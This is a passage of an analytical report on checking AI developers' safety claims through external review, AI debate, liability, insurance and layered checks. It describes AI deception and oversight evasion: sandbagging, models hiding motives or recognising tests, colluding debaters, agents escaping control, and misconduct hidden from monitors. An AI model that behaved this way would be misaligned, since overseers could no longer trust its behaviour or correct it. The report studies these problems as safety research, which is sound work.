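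Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about AI. They think pressure for speed and the use of AI to write documents could lead to safety cases that don't reflect the understanding they are supposed to demonstrate. Reviewers may not notice. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that reviewers can mistake familiar, fluent text for real understanding until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

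The reformers have a good argument against uncontested hearings, since a hearing serves little purpose without an opponent. A deadline is more dangerous when there is a real dispute. If the commission's 1972 hearing had been limited to a few weeks, it would have ended long before its 125th day, and Rosen and Colmar's advice might have stayed in the files.

### Why an opponent helps a judge who knows less

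In the earlier example of firms with test certificates, buyers had to be suspicious enough to treat silence as bad news. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that rivals can protect even a judge who isn't suspicious.

Suppose a system passed six safety tests and failed four, and a judge must decide whether to approve it. She believes whatever anyone proves to her and never wonders what they left out. If she hears only from the developer, it shows her the six passes and she approves the system. If she also hears from an opponent who has the same ten results and wants the system refused, the opponent shows her the four failures, so she sees the whole record.

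Milgrom and Roberts allow the parties to hide facts but not to forge them. Their result holds if, whenever the judge is about to make the wrong decision, someone prefers the right one and can prove the facts that would lead her to it. It can fail if the opponent has seen only one of the four failures, or is a rival developer whose own system fails the same tests, since both companies may then prefer to keep quiet.

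Someone also has to look for the evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked whether a decision-maker should hire one neutral investigator or pay an advocate for each side. They assumed that she can't see how hard anyone has looked, so she can base pay only on her decision.

Suppose an assessor wants evidence both for and against releasing a system. Searching for either kind costs $10,000 and succeeds half the time. She will release the system if she sees only favourable evidence, refuse it if she sees only unfavourable evidence, and order a limited trial if she sees both or neither.

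A single investigator has no reason to search both sides. If she searches one side, she has a 50% chance of finding something that lets the assessor make a clear decision. If she searches both, she has a 25% chance of finding both kinds of evidence and a 25% chance of finding neither, so the chance of a clear decision is still 50%. The second search costs her another $10,000 and can't raise her expected pay, however the assessor sets the fees.

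Hiring two advocates solves this problem. Each receives a fee only if the decision goes her way, which requires her to find something while her opponent finds nothing. She has a 25% chance of winning if she searches and no chance if she doesn't. A fee of slightly more than $40,000 therefore gives both a reason to search, and the assessor pays about $20,000 in total on average, which is what the two searches cost.

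The contrast is sharpest at a 50% success rate. If each search succeeded one time in five, a single investigator would do both searches for a large enough fee. But she would cost about $26,700 on average, while the two advocates would still cost about $20,000.

Advocates hide whatever hurts their own side, so the assessor depends on the opponent to find it. Together, the two theories suggest three conditions for adversarial review to work.

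1. The challenger and the counterpart have opposed interests.
2. Both have access to the same evidence.
3. The judge can check the claims on which the dispute turns.

The cooling hearings came close to meeting all three, although the challengers had to fight for documents. At the aducanumab meeting, the FDA official who presented the evidence favoured approval, as Biogen did. The committee heard a real dispute mainly because the agency's statistician disagreed with his colleagues.

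### Outsiders review two AI safety arguments

External reviewers have begun to attack AI developers' arguments. One target was a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, the developer argued, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and it would need situational awareness, a basic grasp of what it is and where it is running. Tests suggested that Gemini had neither ability.

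*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and others, describes how six reviewers attacked this argument. Each worked about one day a week for three months. They saw only published material, and their only contact with Google DeepMind was when it clarified the main claim at the start and commented on their draft near the end. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they answered some questions alone before comparing answers so that they wouldn't simply agree with one another.

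They first had trouble working out what the case covered. It didn't define severe harm, so they supplied their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. It applied to "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether that meant deployment to a research team or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products used around the world. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had relied on the case when deciding to release the model.

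The reviewers then attacked the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing so. The reviewers cited two accidents in which one harmful change got through ordinary checks, although nobody had hidden it. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

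CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Neither accident shows how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. But the developer had claimed that ordinary oversight was enough, and a single large failure seriously weakens that claim.

The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini couldn't do the particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. The developer had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It was also working to improve some of the abilities described in the case as missing, since they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to include the conditions that would invalidate it.

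They turned their main objections into three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. Their objections were that it relied on tests, relied on human oversight, and left out how the company had developed the model. Counter-cases resemble the "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that bodies such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. But they add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weaker evidence against using the two together.

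The reviewers were strict in applying the standards for a deployment decision to what may have been a research exercise, and they used a framework that Bloomfield had helped create. Even so, without privileged access, they raised several problems that a reader of the original case could easily have missed.

METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff read the uncensored report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and other internal evidence. They also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of facts their judgement would depend on, such as whether training had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

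Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The finding may have surprised the Anthropic staff who wrote the report, in which case METR's question corrected what the company knew as well as what it disclosed.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. During the review, the number of significant issues it listed fell from six to three, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Two of the remaining three were that the model might conceal a bad motive without ever writing about it, and that it might recognise Anthropic's tests without any visible reasoning. METR concluded that these problems didn't make sabotage likely, partly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason won't reassure anyone assessing a more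 capable model.

The review had limits. METR planned to interview several employees to check the company's answers but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown. Anthropic could also review the text before publication, although METR says this led to no changes.

Anthropic had already released both models when METR's official review began, and Google DeepMind had no obligation to answer Barrett's team. Both groups had expertise and a good deal of independence, but they lacked the standing to force a change, which effective challenge in banks also requires.

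### When AI systems argue before a weaker judge

Human reviewers may eventually be unable to follow a capable system's work well enough to attack it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using a second AI system as the opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, two systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped lies would be easier to expose than to defend, which would let the judge rely on systems much cleverer than she is.

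Some of the best results come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Each question was about a short story and had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a strong model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

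Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. Weaker AI models acting as judges scored 76%, compared with 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

An earlier experiment with human debaters, led by Julian Michael at New York University, compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% with the adviser. Having an opponent seems to have helped the judges beyond the extra information they received.

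In both experiments the judge lacked information, which a debater could supply by quoting the right sentence from the story. Quotations may not be enough when the judge lacks expertise. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and science. Weaker models judged stronger ones and could see the whole question. Debate still worked better than a single adviser, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

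These models are now old, and stronger debaters might explain difficult material better or mislead more skilfully. So far, the experiments support debate most strongly where the judge has not seen the evidence but could understand it.

In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and others at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched how a developer could build a safety case on debate. They imagined an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would train the system through debate and then argue for four claims:

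1. The system has become good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest after release.
4. Its work can tolerate some errors.

The sketch lets an assessor see which claim is weakest. A developer can measure whether a system wins debates, but can't yet show that winning implies honesty. The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. If a system writes thousands of research reports, a few false ones may do little damage, but one dishonest decision about a power grid could be disastrous.

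### Flaws that nobody can find, and opponents who don't oppose

A dishonest debater can win by making its argument too long to check. It breaks the argument for a false claim into many plausible steps, and its opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 after running debates between people.

Suppose an argument has 200 steps and one is false. A judge who has time to check ten at random has a 5% chance of choosing the false one. She can't just side with an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

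This violates the third condition, that the judge can check the claims that decide the dispute. The two debaters may have opposed interests and the same evidence, and the honest one may even know the answer, but Milgrom and Roberts's result requires that someone can prove the answer to the judge.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which the opponent estimates how likely each step of an argument is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw. The opponent earns a reward for estimates that the other side can't show to be wrong. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if the honest argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in these estimates. Nobody has established how many real safety arguments meet that condition.

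Debate also fails if the opponents don't really oppose each other, which violates the first condition. Developers often use two copies of the same model as debaters and reward each for beating the other. If both copies have learned a different goal, such as keeping a flaw hidden from people, each may serve that goal better by not mentioning the flaw. The Hugging Face attack showed that supposedly isolated agents can cooperate.

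Copies can also fail without cooperating. If a model doesn't know that a certain chemical is dangerous, a second copy won't know either, and both will miss the danger even though they debate sincerely and their interests are opposed.

Using a model from another developer reduces both problems, although models trained on similar data may share many blind spots. An assessor can also plant known flaws in some of the arguments and count how many the opponent reports. If it reports 90 out of 100, she has a reasonable estimate of how often it catches flaws of that kind. But an opponent that can tell planted flaws from real ones could report all the planted ones and withhold the rest.

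## Making someone pay when the assessment was wrong

Disclosure duties, inspections, tests and adversarial reviews all require someone on the assessor's side to understand the system. Liability requires the state to know much less. If a developer has to pay for whatever harm its system does, it has a reason to look for the dangers itself and to choose the cheapest precautions that work. After an accident, a court only has to establish who caused it and how much damage it did.

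That is true of strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the other main rule, negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, so a court has to work out which precautions were worth taking. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, stresses this difference in what courts need to know. A judge who has to decide whether a developer tested a model carefully enough faces the same expertise gap as an assessor. Negligence also lets a firm that has taken proper care ignore any harm that remains, so it may run a dangerous activity on too large a scale.

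### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for deciding whether to control a risk through lawsuits or safety rules.

| Consideration | Liability works better when | How it applies to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The firm knows more than the regulator | Usually the developer, though its own system may surprise it |
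| Can the firm pay? | Its assets cover the harm it might do | Yes for ordinary harm, no for a catastrophe |
| Would anyone sue? | Victims can tell who harmed them and have enough at stake | Often uncertain, since harm may be hard to trace to a model |
| What does it cost to run? | Accidents are rare, because courts act only after one | Cheap until something goes wrong |

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) recommends combining the two. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while firms take too little care because they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Since these failures have different causes, each method can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

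### A firm with too little to lose

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do treats a huge judgment as no worse than losing everything it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this with the example of a power company that, because it has only $100 million to lose, builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a $30 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%. The precaution would prevent $900 million of harm on average, so society is much better off if the developer buys it. But if the developer can lose at most $2 billion, the precaution saves it only 0.9% of $2 billion, or $18 million, on average. That is less than the $30 million price, so the developer doesn't buy it.

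Changing the rules can change the developer's decision.

| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the developer on average | Does it spend the $30 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and it can pay the full $100 billion | $900 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, and it can lose only $2 billion | $18 million | No |
| Negligence, and it can lose only $2 billion | $20 million | No |
| A charge equal to the average harm, paid in advance | $900 million | Yes |
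| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can check the precaution | $900 million | Yes |
| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can't check it | Nothing | No |

Negligence does slightly better than strict liability here because a developer that takes the precaution escapes liability altogether. A developer with $3.2 billion to lose would buy the precaution under negligence, where it would save $32 million, but not under strict liability, where it would save $28.8 million. Negligence has this advantage only if a court knows that the precaution existed and was worth the money.

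The charge works because the developer could afford it. The developer would pay $1 billion without the precaution and $100 million with it. But whoever sets the charge has to know both probabilities, and a regulator who knew them could order the precaution instead.

Insurers have the same need for information. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their care and less careful when they can't. A fully insured firm that pays the same premium however it behaves has no financial reason to be careful.

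The largest AI developers could lose much more than $2 billion, since investors value them at hundreds of billions. But after a catastrophe, much of that value could disappear before any victim collected a judgment.

### Raising the penalty when detection is poor

A firm that might not be caught also takes too little care. If victims can trace only one accident in five to the firm responsible, a firm that does $10 million of harm in each accident pays $2 million on average. A court can correct this by awarding $50 million when victims do trace an accident to the firm. In general, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection.

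Shavell would therefore impose extra damages on a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not on one that causes harm openly. Similarly, an AI developer that deleted its agents' records would deserve a heavier penalty than one that kept them.

Raising the penalty to make up for undetected incidents stops working when the penalty exceeds what the firm owns. If courts detect only one in ten incidents that each do $1 billion of harm, the right penalty for a detected incident is $10 billion. A developer with $2 billion can't pay that, so its average cost per incident is only $200 million.

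### How nuclear operators share the bill

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the American nuclear industry can owe the public after an accident. Companies had been reluctant to invest in reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the limit helped persuade them. In return, reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

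Operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage is greater, the operators of all large American reactors cover the excess in equal amounts per reactor, up to about $158 million each, according to CRS (2025). A possible 5% surcharge could raise this limit to $165.9 million, which would bring total coverage to about $16.1 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

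A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. This gives operators a financial reason to support the peer reviews run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But the company responsible for the accident owes no more per reactor under the sharing scheme than the other companies do. The risk of losing a valuable plant probably does more to make it careful than the risk of paying victims.

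Insurers also have a reason to inspect. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies, sells the first layer of cover, with a lifetime limit of $500 million per site, according to ANI's *Insurance*. Its engineers visit plants, and their findings can affect the premium. An insurer can more easily check that a pump works than judge how well a company trains its operators, Shavell's own example of care that an insurer might miss. Insurers also have few accidents from which to calculate a price. After Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

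Japan set no limit on an operator's liability, but required TEPCO to carry only 120 billion yen of cover for the Fukushima plant, then roughly $1.5 billion. Compensation came to many times that amount, and the government financed it and took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO had not prepared for the tsunami despite its unlimited liability, perhaps because it had dismissed the danger, and it could not have paid the victims alone.

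### Vioxx and the protection of approval

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 with the FDA's approval. A trial published the following year found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. In September 2004 it withdrew Vioxx after a trial against a placebo found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

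Merck won most of the Vioxx cases that reached a verdict, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits, without admitting fault. That was slightly less than two years of Vioxx sales at their 2003 level, so it is hard to say whether the prospect of paying that much would have deterred a company that expected to win.

The lawsuits also exposed documents that regulators had not seen. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had consulted for the patients suing Merck, used them in a 2008 article in JAMA, a medical journal. They reported that Merck's internal analyses in April 2001 had shown more deaths among patients taking Vioxx in two dementia trials, and that the company did not promptly give these analyses to the FDA. Merck disputed this. An assessor could learn a lot from similar documents about an AI system, though probably years after its release.

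FDA approval did not stop patients from suing Merck. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a claim against another drug maker, Wyeth, by a Vermont musician who had lost an arm because of its nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the court held that Wyeth was still responsible for its warnings and could have strengthened them. A year earlier, the court had ruled that federal approval protected makers of the most strictly reviewed medical devices from many similar claims, because Congress had written a different law for devices.

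The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce its penalty. They reason that fear of being sued can discourage innovations that benefit society more than the firm. This approach could suit AI if the standard were good. But if a developer knows more than the people who approved its model, approval would protect it from liability for the dangers they missed. A law could at least withdraw the protection from a developer that withheld relevant facts. Michigan's liability protection for drug makers, which the state repealed in 2023, had such an exception.

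### Bank capital, bonuses and rescue

Banks have to put some of their owners' money at risk in advance. If a bank has lent $100 billion, including $10 billion from shareholders, the shareholders bear the first $10 billion of losses. If they had put in only $2 billion, depositors or their insurer would bear any losses above $2 billion. Shavell warns that requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets can exclude small firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. For AI, this could leave the market to a few rich developers.

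Some rules target the pay of the people who made the decision. Since 2015, British regulators have required large banks to be able to reclaim a senior banker's bonus for at least seven years after awarding it. In 2010 Congress told American regulators to restrict bank bonuses that encourage excessive risk, but fifteen years later they had still not finished the rule. An AI developer could hold back part of an executive's shares for several years and cancel them if a safety claim she signed turned out to be reckless.

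Rescues weaken these incentives. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its shareholders lost their money, but the government protected all deposits, even those above the $250,000 insurance limit. Large depositors elsewhere could conclude they needn't check how safe their bank was. German savings banks provide better evidence, because a legal dispute led the government to end its guarantees for them. Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler found that the banks then lent less to their riskiest borrowers. A government that considers its AI companies vital to national security might rescue them too, and their investors may already expect it.

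### Charging developers for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, addressed the limited-assets problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous systems and require them to carry insurance. He would also let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it took before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or leave no court able to order payment.

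In the earlier example, suppose the developer also has a 20% chance of a near miss and the precaution would cut this to 2%. The precaution already saves the developer $18 million by making a disaster less likely, so it needs to save another $12 million to be worth buying. Damages of about $67 million per near miss are enough, because cutting the chance of paying them by 18 percentage points saves about $12 million on average. The developer could easily pay $67 million, although it could never pay for the disaster.

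American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. Weil's proposal would therefore require courts or legislators to change the rules. Courts would also need to estimate how many near misses occur for every disaster, and experts disagree about this. Developers might also hide near misses. American aviation regulators reduce this risk by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, and AI law could include a similar exception.

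In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a scheme closer to Price-Anderson. The developer alone would be liable for critical incidents, even if it had not been careless. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as he thinks they have done in nuclear power. In a companion paper, he suggests that the government insure the catastrophes no company would cover and set each developer's fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. He would pay those surveyed in a way designed to reward honest answers.

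Trout's proposal depends on insurers becoming good at judging AI systems, and they would start with even less experience than nuclear insurers had. The cover now available is also small compared with the $500 million that a single American nuclear site has to carry. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure.

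Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare in 2024 that liability can usefully support AI regulation but has serious limits as a substitute for it. Vioxx patients waited three years after the drug's withdrawal for a settlement, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. Courts also can't compensate victims for a disaster that kills them or destroys the economy. Weil's near-miss damages would address part of this problem, but only if smaller accidents with the same causes happen first.

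### The law and the lawsuits so far

American law leaves much of this to existing state rules on negligence, defective products and deception. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act add fines for breaking their safety and reporting duties, but the fines are small for a large developer. They are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Another California law, in force since January 2026, stops developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability law in 2025. A revised EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software sold from December 2026, but only for certain kinds of harm to individuals, so a company hacked by an AI agent couldn't use it to claim compensation.

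The early lawsuits mostly concern chatbots. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to its attorney general's office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state accuses the company of hiding risks from users, including children, and wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. The claims include negligence and strict liability, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

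California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. The complaint also cites more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself, that they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

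OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

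California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. It also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost the company much more.

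British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the company failed to report a user's violent activity before a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits have asked a court to halt AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to a MediaPost report relayed by Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

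### Penalties for the system

Nobody can sue the AI system itself, and it has no money to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024) proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts, partly to give them something to gain from cooperating with people. This might help with a system that valued its property and expected courts to last, but a system with its own money could also pay people to help it.

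For now, the nearest thing to a penalty is correction in training. A fine gives a person a reason to behave differently, whereas training changes the system itself, making it less likely to do whatever its trainers penalize. Trainers can penalize only what they detect, so the system may learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it, as happened in the OpenAI experiment on reasoning traces. In 2024, Anthropic researchers also found that training a deliberately compromised model to behave safely could make it better at hiding the flaw.

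Suppose a system misbehaves 100 times in a month, 80 times clumsily and 20 times in ways that are hard to see. A monitor catches 90% of the clumsy cases and 5% of the hidden ones, or 73 in all. After correction, the clumsy cases disappear but the hidden ones double to 40, of which the monitor catches two. Recorded misconduct has fallen by 97%, but actual misconduct by only 60%. A harsher correction wouldn't help, because it would still apply only to the cases the monitor caught. Raising the penalty to make up for poor detection works on a firm that considers its chances of being caught, but nobody has shown that it works on a system in training.

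### Who could have foreseen the harm

Liability falls on the developer, so it can influence the AI system only through what the developer does. It can deter the developer only if someone there could have foreseen the danger. Like a firm that posts a bond because it misjudges its own risk, a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe will decline to take precautions in good faith, even if it could pay for all the damage.

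Unlike a duty to disclose what a developer already knows, strict liability at least gives it a reason to look for dangers it hasn't noticed. Courts can weaken this incentive by excusing accidents that seem too strange to have been foreseen. Shavell criticises such excuses partly for this reason, and partly because almost any accident looks improbable when described in enough detail. The EU directive contains a similar defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove it. A developer could try to use this defence whenever a model showed an ability that no test had revealed.

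L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified the same challenge. That may help it argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it would also make it harder for any of these labs to claim they couldn't have foreseen the next attack.

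## Combining checks and setting limits that need no expert judgement

Regulators rarely rely on one check, because every kind sometimes fails. A large American bank files quarterly returns, has examiners in the building, and must hold capital in case both fail to reveal a problem. Nuclear engineers call this layered approach "defence in depth". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests it for AI too, and compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which fully prevents infection alone.

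Suppose an assessor has four checks, each of which misses one danger in ten. If the checks fail for unrelated reasons, all four will miss the same danger only once in 10,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if they fail for the same reason, the rate could be as high as one in ten.

### When one cause defeats every check

In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. The plant had several such systems so that one could take over if another failed, but their cables ran close together. Operators had to cool the core with other pumps.

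Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed the same year. It assumes that a fraction of each component's failures, called beta (β), has a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of n checks misses a danger with probability Q, the chance that they all miss it is about:

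βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Each of the assessor's four checks misses 10% of dangers (Q = 10%). If a tenth of each check's failures share one cause, that cause makes all four checks miss the same 1% of dangers, and independent failures add less than 0.01%. Together the checks miss about one danger in 100, a hundred times as many as she would expect if all their failures were independent. Even if only 1% of each check's failures share a cause, the four checks together miss about one danger in 900.

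A fifth check of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would defeat it too. But a poor check that misses half of all dangers, for unrelated reasons, would cut the overall miss rate from about one in 100 to one in 200. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly argue that researchers should often prefer an AI safety technique that fails more often if it fails for different reasons than the others. They tentatively conclude that many current techniques share weaknesses. One possible shared weakness is that developers may skip any technique that makes their product less useful, for commercial reasons.

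Reactor analysts can estimate beta from decades of equipment failures. AI assessors have no such records, and their beta may not stay constant, because whoever is being assessed can deliberately look for a way to satisfy all the checks at once. A developer that falsifies its test records misleads the regulator who receives them, the inspector who samples them and the challenger who builds an argument on them.

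An AI system can defeat several checks without anyone planning it. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 unsafe versions of a model recognise when someone is assessing them and behave well enough to pass all four checks. Each of the other 990 has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing each check, so on average only 0.1 of them pass all four. The versions that recognise assessment make up 1% of the unsafe versions but 99% of those that pass. A developer that keeps retraining until a model passes every check is therefore selecting for the ability to recognise assessment. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough alone, because that approach focuses on preventing accidents.

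Using AI systems as checkers adds another shared cause of failure, since similar models have similar blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

The table shows which remedies are likely to fail together. These are judgements based on how each remedy works, because nobody has measured the overlaps.

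| Pair of remedies | If the developer is hiding something | If the system behaves well only when judged |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and embedded evaluators | Usually fail separately, since staff and logs can contradict a report | Fail together if nobody at the developer has noticed |
| Disclosure and independent tests | Fail separately if the assessor keeps her questions secret | Fail together, since the developer can only report what its own tests found |
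| Embedded evaluators and independent tests | Fail separately, unless the developer controls access to both | Partly separate if evaluators can read records of real use |
| Disclosure and adversarial review | Fail together if challengers see only the developer's file | Fail together if the file contains only test results |
| Independent tests and adversarial review | Fail separately if challengers can also question staff | Fail together if challengers rely on the same tests |
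| Liability and any earlier check | Partly separate, since lawsuits can expose hidden documents | Often fail together, since the same results reassure the developer |
| A fixed limit and any earlier check | Fail separately if an outsider enforces the limit | Fail separately, unless the system can get round the limit |

The remedies overlap more in the right-hand column because most of them depend on how the system behaves when someone is watching. An assessor worried mainly about the system will therefore gain more from records of real use or a fixed limit than from another test.

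### The bank leverage ratio

When a regulator cannot work out how large a risk is from any combination of checks, she can still cap the possible harm with a rule that does not depend on the firm's own analysis. Bank regulators do this by setting a minimum leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total assets.

Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, so its leverage ratio is 4%. Under risk-weighted rules, safer assets count for less. If the bank's assets count as $40 billion, its risk-weighted ratio is 10%. If the bank then adjusts its internal models so that the same assets count as $25 billion, its risk-weighted ratio rises to 16% even though the bank is no safer, while its leverage ratio stays at 4%.

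A crude rule of this kind can also make firms more honest. Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, used an economic model to show that supervisors who struggle to catch or punish dishonest banks may need such a rule to get truthful reports. A bank that must hold a minimum amount of capital whatever risk it reports saves less by understating its risk, and it has more to lose if supervisors punish it.

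The best-known evidence for the leverage ratio comes from *The dog and the frisbee*, by the Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros (2012). The paper looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, these 37 banks' risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference.

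For about 8,500 mostly small American banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio and may have responded by buying riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would pick up.

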